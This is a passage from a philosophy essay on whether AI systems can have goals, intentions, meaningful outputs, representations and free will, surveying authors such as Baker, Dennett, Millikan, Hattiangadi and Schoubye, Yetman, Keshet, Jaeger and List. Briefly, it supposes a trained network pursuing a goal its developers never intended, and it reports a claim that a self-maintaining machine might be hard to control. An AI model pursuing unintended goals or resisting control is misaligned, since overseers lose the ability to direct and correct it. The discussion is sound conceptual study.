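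Ted's story is convincing about blame, but blame is a poor guide to who has the goal. Suppose Ted had trained a guard dog to attack strangers. We would blame Ted for an attack, but the dog would still have wanted to bite. A defender of the argument could say that Ted's training relied on wants the dog already had, whereas the robot had none. If so, the robot lacks goals for some reason other than having a designer.

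It also matters whether the maker is still in control. The notes discuss an android, imagined by the philosopher Susan Wolf, whose programmer directs its every thought and movement from moment to moment. They compare it to a remotely operated vehicle, which has no agency apart from its operator's. Ted's robot is different because it would go on guarding the shack after Ted had died and no longer wanted anything. His earlier wants would still explain how it came to guard the shack.

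### Baker's argument and Berkich's reply

Lynne Rudder Baker argued that the obstacle is the kind of thought an intention requires. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, claims that this is a fundamental limit on artificial models of human intelligence. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
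3. Machines cannot have such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

Baker adopted Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend something is to think, approvingly, "I shall do it". No description can replace the "I", because Oedipus, for example, can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is demanding his own capture. Baker thought that anyone who can think "I" in this way is conscious of their thoughts as their own. She also thought that a computer only transforms the information it receives according to rules, and that no amount of information about a person implies "that's me". If she was right, a computer can't lie, make a promise or even try to avoid a mistake.

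Berkich rejects the second premise. Davidson's theory requires only a favourable attitude and a belief that together cause the action in the right way. The belief concerns what the agent's own action will achieve, which seems to require the agent to think of itself as "I". But Berkich points out that an agent can have a belief that is in fact about itself without thinking of itself that way. This takes self-representation, not self-consciousness. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would lose time he needed to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. Baker later accepted something similar, writing that a dog who digs up a bone reasons from its own point of view without having any concept of itself.

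The maze program described earlier shows how little self-representation may require. The program has to keep track of which cell it is in, but it doesn't have to be conscious. That cell counts as its *own* position because it is the one that changes when the program moves.

Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. On this picture, a programmed machine is like a toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disk, which fixes everything the car does in advance. But a car with an echo-locator could cut notches in its own disk as it met obstacles. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity did something comparable when they mapped the ground and compared possible routes. Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention, and admits that it takes further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

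Berkich's reply makes it plausible that a machine could form an intention without being self-conscious. But it doesn't settle whose intention that would be, since mission control chose where the rovers were going. According to the course notes, even a machine that learns by reward and punishment has only agency derived from whoever rewards and punishes it.

### Goals that people did not choose

People like sugar and fear falling because of evolution, not by choice, and they get many of their other goals from parents and teachers. If a goal can't be one's own because it came from elsewhere, then nobody has any goals of their own.

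A goal can come from somebody else's intention and still belong to the animal that has it. A defender of the argument from design can reply that evolution, unlike a machine's maker, wants nothing, so our goals can't be evolution's. But people who wanted something also shaped sheepdogs. For centuries shepherds bred from the dogs that were best at herding, and a collie's urge to circle sheep exists largely because shepherds wanted it to, but the urge is still the collie's.

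In 1987 Dennett raised the same problem about meaning with the example of an American drinks machine. The machine goes into a certain state, which he calls Q, when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug puts it into Q, it has made a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin is so similar to a quarter that it also puts the machine into Q. If the new owners chose the machine because it detects quarter-balboas, Q now indicates quarter-balboas and an American quarter would produce a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

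Most people would say that Q has only derived intentionality, because its meaning depends on what the owners use it for. Dennett thought that much the same is true of our own inner states, with natural selection in place of the owners. Their meaning depends on their function, and where that function is unclear, there may be no deeper fact about what they mean.

Searle disagreed because he thought human thoughts have intrinsic intentionality, while a machine's symbols mean something only to its users. Keshet (2026) illustrates the contrast in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty rather than mistaken, and its reading means nothing to the thermometer.

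The vending machine example shows that a system's inner workings may not be enough to settle what its states are about. It doesn't show that people's thoughts get their meaning in the same way, and Searle could say that we simply know what we are thinking about. But the thermometer example makes the gap between people and machines look wider than it is, because a thermometer does nothing with its reading. A thermostat uses its reading to control the heater, whether or not anybody looks at the dial. The thermostat still fails if "means something to the system" requires consciousness, but if it only requires that the system use the information for itself, the thermostat has at least a small part of what the thermometer lacks.

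### Does training count as selection?

Training, not a programmer, set the weights that extend a route square by square in the Sokoban network. On Millikan's theory, a part can have a function because earlier copies of it did something useful, and training may provide such a history.

In ordinary training, a program measures the network's error and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight a little would reduce it. It changes all the weights slightly in the helpful direction and repeats this many times. The weights after one step are therefore almost a copy of the weights before it. Training tends to keep groups of weights that help the network do well and to change those that do harm. Many developers also shrink the weights slightly at every step, so a group that has stopped helping tends to fade.

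Unlike natural selection, which preserves variants that *did* well, a training algorithm calculates which change *would* do well and makes it without trying out rivals. The first version of a useful pattern is therefore not a copy of anything that worked, but later versions are, and they exist partly because the earlier ones helped. That seems close enough to Millikan's definition, although she had separate items such as hearts in mind, and a network in training is more like one heart under constant repair. Copies of a finished network fit the definition better. If a company installs a thousand copies of a model that did well in tests, each copy exists because of the original's performance.

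Training can also produce a goal that the developers never had. Suppose a developer wants a network to reach the goal square, but in every training maze that square is in the top right corner. The network may learn to head for the corner instead. In a new maze with the goal square elsewhere, it still goes to the corner, finding a way round any wall. The developer gave the rewards, as the course notes would point out, but never wanted the network to go to an empty corner, so the network can't have borrowed that goal from the developer.

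Under Millikan's theory, however, reaching the corner is not the network's function. Training strengthened the habit of heading there because it led to the goal square, so the network's function is arguably to reach the goal square, which it fails to do in the new maze. Similarly, a taste for sweetness presumably evolved because sweet food provided energy, but people who drink diet cola want the sweetness. A history of selection may explain what a system is supposed to do but not what it is now trying to do.

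### Are the outputs of language models meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had the right intentions, and that language models lack them.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a piece of sports equipment, which everyone else can see, so they assume she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. The intention needn't be conscious and can be *implicit*, meaning a link between an inner representation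 and what the speaker says.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for several reasons that language models lack even implicit intentions. Before a model processes a text, another program splits it into tokens based on how common strings are, not whether they are meaningful. The token for "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing in it marks its data as language.

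The point about "bat" is true only where the text enters the network. Each later layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" soon differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. In the experiments on planning, activations for "accountant" caused a model to write "an" before it reached that word. These activations are an inner representation that explains what the model writes, which is quite close to an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that they represent the *word* "accountant" and not accountants. This objection is better than the one about "bat", and it doesn't depend on how the text becomes tokens.

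#### Borrowing a meaning

Perhaps a model's words are about accountants because the people it learned from used them that way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version of this reply by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. In one example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was in fact proved by Gödel. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. The name refers to Peano because of its history in her community, and a language model learns from text with the same history.

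Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. On their view, a speaker who borrows a name's meaning must intend to use the name as others do. But the aardvark's owner intends to use the name differently. It is less obvious that someone who has no such plan needs a further intention to use it in the usual way.

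Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members happened to write the same texts as we do, a model trained on those texts would have the same weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to the statistics of text and not to whether anyone can understand it. The example shows that the weights alone don't determine what the words mean. But the same is true of state Q in the vending machine, and on views like Mandelkern and Linzen's it is true of Lucy's brain.

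In their view, people read a meaning into a model's output, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* has a real meaning, but only because the copier preserves Rachel Carson's, and a model doesn't copy. The model seems to fall between the ant and the photocopier. The ant spells a sentence by accident, but a model that answers "a bat" when someone asks for a flying mammal does so because many people have written about bats, which is a good reason to think its answer has at least a derived meaning.

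### Yetman on representation

A narrower question is whether anything inside a language model represents anything. According to Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- *Information.* R carries information about z. The amount is H(R) − H(R|z), where H(R) is how uncertain R is and H(R|z) is how uncertain it still is once we know z. If a cell is equally likely to be wall or open space and R always matches it, R carries 1 bit. If R is unrelated to the cell, it carries 0.
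- *Exploitability.* The system can use this information.
- *Behaviour.* Using it allows the system to behave in ways that are related to z and don't break down when conditions change slightly.
- *Role.* R is part of the mechanism that causes this behaviour.

A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who uses it only to mop up milk. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had, but it doesn't represent them, because nobody's route depends on them.

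The main rival explanation is that a language model works like an enormous look-up table, which stores answers without representing anything. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman describes two experiments that tested whether models fail in this way:

- Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They left a quarter of the possible games out of its training, then tested it on games of every kind. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time.
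- Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then reassigned the names so that every pairing was new but the colours kept the same relations to one another, and the model scored 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it scored 13%.

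These results are hard to explain if the models only looked up stored answers. Yetman accepts that they don't prove the models have representations. Proving that requires experiments that change an internal state and check whether behaviour changes to match. The Sokoban network's route channels pass this test. The map that a probe decoded from GPT-OSS-20B carries information about the maze, but it is unclear whether the model uses it, because patching a single layer changed nothing.

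Yetman doesn't claim that models have beliefs, and takes no position on whether they represent the world or only text. The four conditions don't cover where a state came from or whether it means anything to the system, and a thermostat's sensor seems to meet them. The conditions are therefore a good answer to the claim that models only look things up, but meeting them doesn't show that a model has original intentionality in Searle's sense.

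### Sampling and choosing

Keshet argues that language models can't be morally responsible for what they write. Responsibility requires an agent to commit itself to an action and regard it as its own, and Keshet thinks this takes intrinsic intentionality. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one by a weighted random draw. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but Keshet points out that this randomness doesn't make the model their author. A model may state that people ought to keep their promises, and later defend breaking one, without regarding either statement as binding.

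Keshet is right that the random draw adds no more agency than the radium randomizer in Dennett's chess computer. But it doesn't remove any either, and a developer can switch it off so that the model always picks the most probable token. If a model chooses anything, it does so in the calculation that makes LEFT much more probable than RIGHT. Keshet thinks this calculation only follows statistical patterns in human text, and describes training as next-token prediction. But developers now also train many models by reinforcement learning, which is closer to learning by trial and error because the model samples whole answers and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

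The claim about commitment is harder to answer. Finding a route round a wall doesn't show that a system is committed to anything. Researchers could test part of the claim by checking whether a model that has made a promise later acts differently *because* it promised, even when the rest of the conversation encourages it to break the promise. This test wouldn't satisfy Keshet if commitment must also mean something to the model.

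### Organisms and algorithms

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) bases original agency on autopoiesis, the way living things make and maintain themselves. An organism's first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm works towards a target that people supply, even one as general as finding patterns in text.

Jaeger also thinks that living things have no separate hardware and software. A cell reads its genes to make proteins, and some of those proteins are the machinery that reads the genes. A program, by contrast, can move from one computer to another and doesn't build the computers it runs on. Jaeger accepts that a program could simulate a self-making system, but doubts that the simulation would be alive, and thinks that putting the program in a robot wouldn't change this. Bruiger similarly argues that things matter to an organism because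 it depends on its surroundings and can die, and that its cells maintain themselves, unlike a robot's parts. Bruiger adds that if anyone built such a machine, it would have a will of its own and might be hard to control.

This is a more principled position than the argument from design, because it applies one standard to people, dogs and machines. It explains why the collie's goals are its own and those of Ted's robot are not, even though people shaped both. But it has the same problem with the salmon that dies after spawning, whose goal isn't its own survival. The network that heads for the corner has nothing at stake, but the corner is nobody else's goal. Jaeger could say that the network has only a tendency, not a goal. But then reaching an outcome by different routes isn't enough for having a goal, and Jaeger needs to explain what else is required.

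Jaeger also argues that algorithms can't deal with ill-defined problems or reach general intelligence. Those are claims about ability, and even if a system became extremely able, it could still be unclear whose goals it serves.

### List's case for free will in AI

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions for free will, and none of them mentions where a system's goals came from:

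- *Intentional agency.* The system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It could take more than one course of action.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would have.

List would ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to think an AI system meets these conditions. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, except that List treats a successful explanation as evidence of a real ability, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

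One objection to attributing goals to an AI system is that it is only an algorithm. List replies that one system can have correct descriptions at several levels. Biologists can describe a voter as a mass of cells and signals, but to explain her vote, political scientists still need to mention what she wants. Similarly, a complete description of a network's arithmetic doesn't show that it has no goals. This is a good reply, and it also answers anyone who thinks Taufeeque and colleagues explained away the Sokoban network's goal by finding its mechanism.

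List uses the same idea to explain how a deterministic system can have alternatives. Suppose a program reaches a fork with two equally short routes. "It is at the fork and wants to reach the goal square" could be true of many exact states of the computer, some of which lead it left and some right. Given only that higher-level description, both moves are possible. However, the computer is in only one of those states. The outcome of a coin toss is also open in this sense, though List can say that a coin fails the first condition because it has no goals. These alternatives would not have satisfied Chisholm, who wanted an agent that no earlier event causes to act.

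Chess computers and thermostats also seem to pursue goals and pick between options. List denies them free will because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice, whereas it may be impractical to explain a sufficiently complex AI system that way. The verdict therefore depends partly on how good we are at explaining things. If researchers found a simple explanation of a language model tomorrow, the model itself would not change. List could reply that we would have lost some evidence of the model's free will, not that the model would have lost its free will. But then the model and the chess computer should differ in some way besides how hard they are to explain, and List says less about what that difference is.

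Many AI systems act only when somebody prompts them. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. List also separates free will from consciousness and from moral responsibility, which requires the ability to think about right and wrong. So List could agree with Keshet that today's models aren't responsible for what they write, but disagree about whether the models can choose.

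### What each side assumes about origins

| View | What makes a goal or meaning a system's own | Assumption about origins |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from design | No designer supplied it | A goal that comes from a maker remains the maker's |
| Baker in 1981 | The system can think "I shall do it" | Rules and information from outside can't produce that thought |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The right intentions lie behind the words | Learning from meaningful text doesn't pass its meaning on |
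| Keshet | It means something to the system, which commits itself to it | Learning statistical patterns can't produce such meaning |
| Jaeger | The system makes and maintains itself | A system's own goals arise only from this process |
| Millikan's theory, applied to training | It comes from the system's own history of selection | Training can do for a network what evolution did for animals |
| Yetman | Not addressed, since the conditions concern representation alone | None, because only present information and use count |
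| List | The system's own beliefs and desires control what it does | None, because only present abilities count |

Experiments could test some of these assumptions better than others. If a network reliably pursued something that its developers neither wanted nor rewarded, this would seriously weaken the argument from design. A robot that built and repaired its own parts would test Jaeger's view, though Jaeger might still object to the computer inside it. Evidence that a model's representations track things in the world, not just words, would weaken Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case. Searle requires a state to mean something to the system itself, and it is much harder to think of a result that would change the mind of someone with this requirement unless they first say how we could tell whether it is met.
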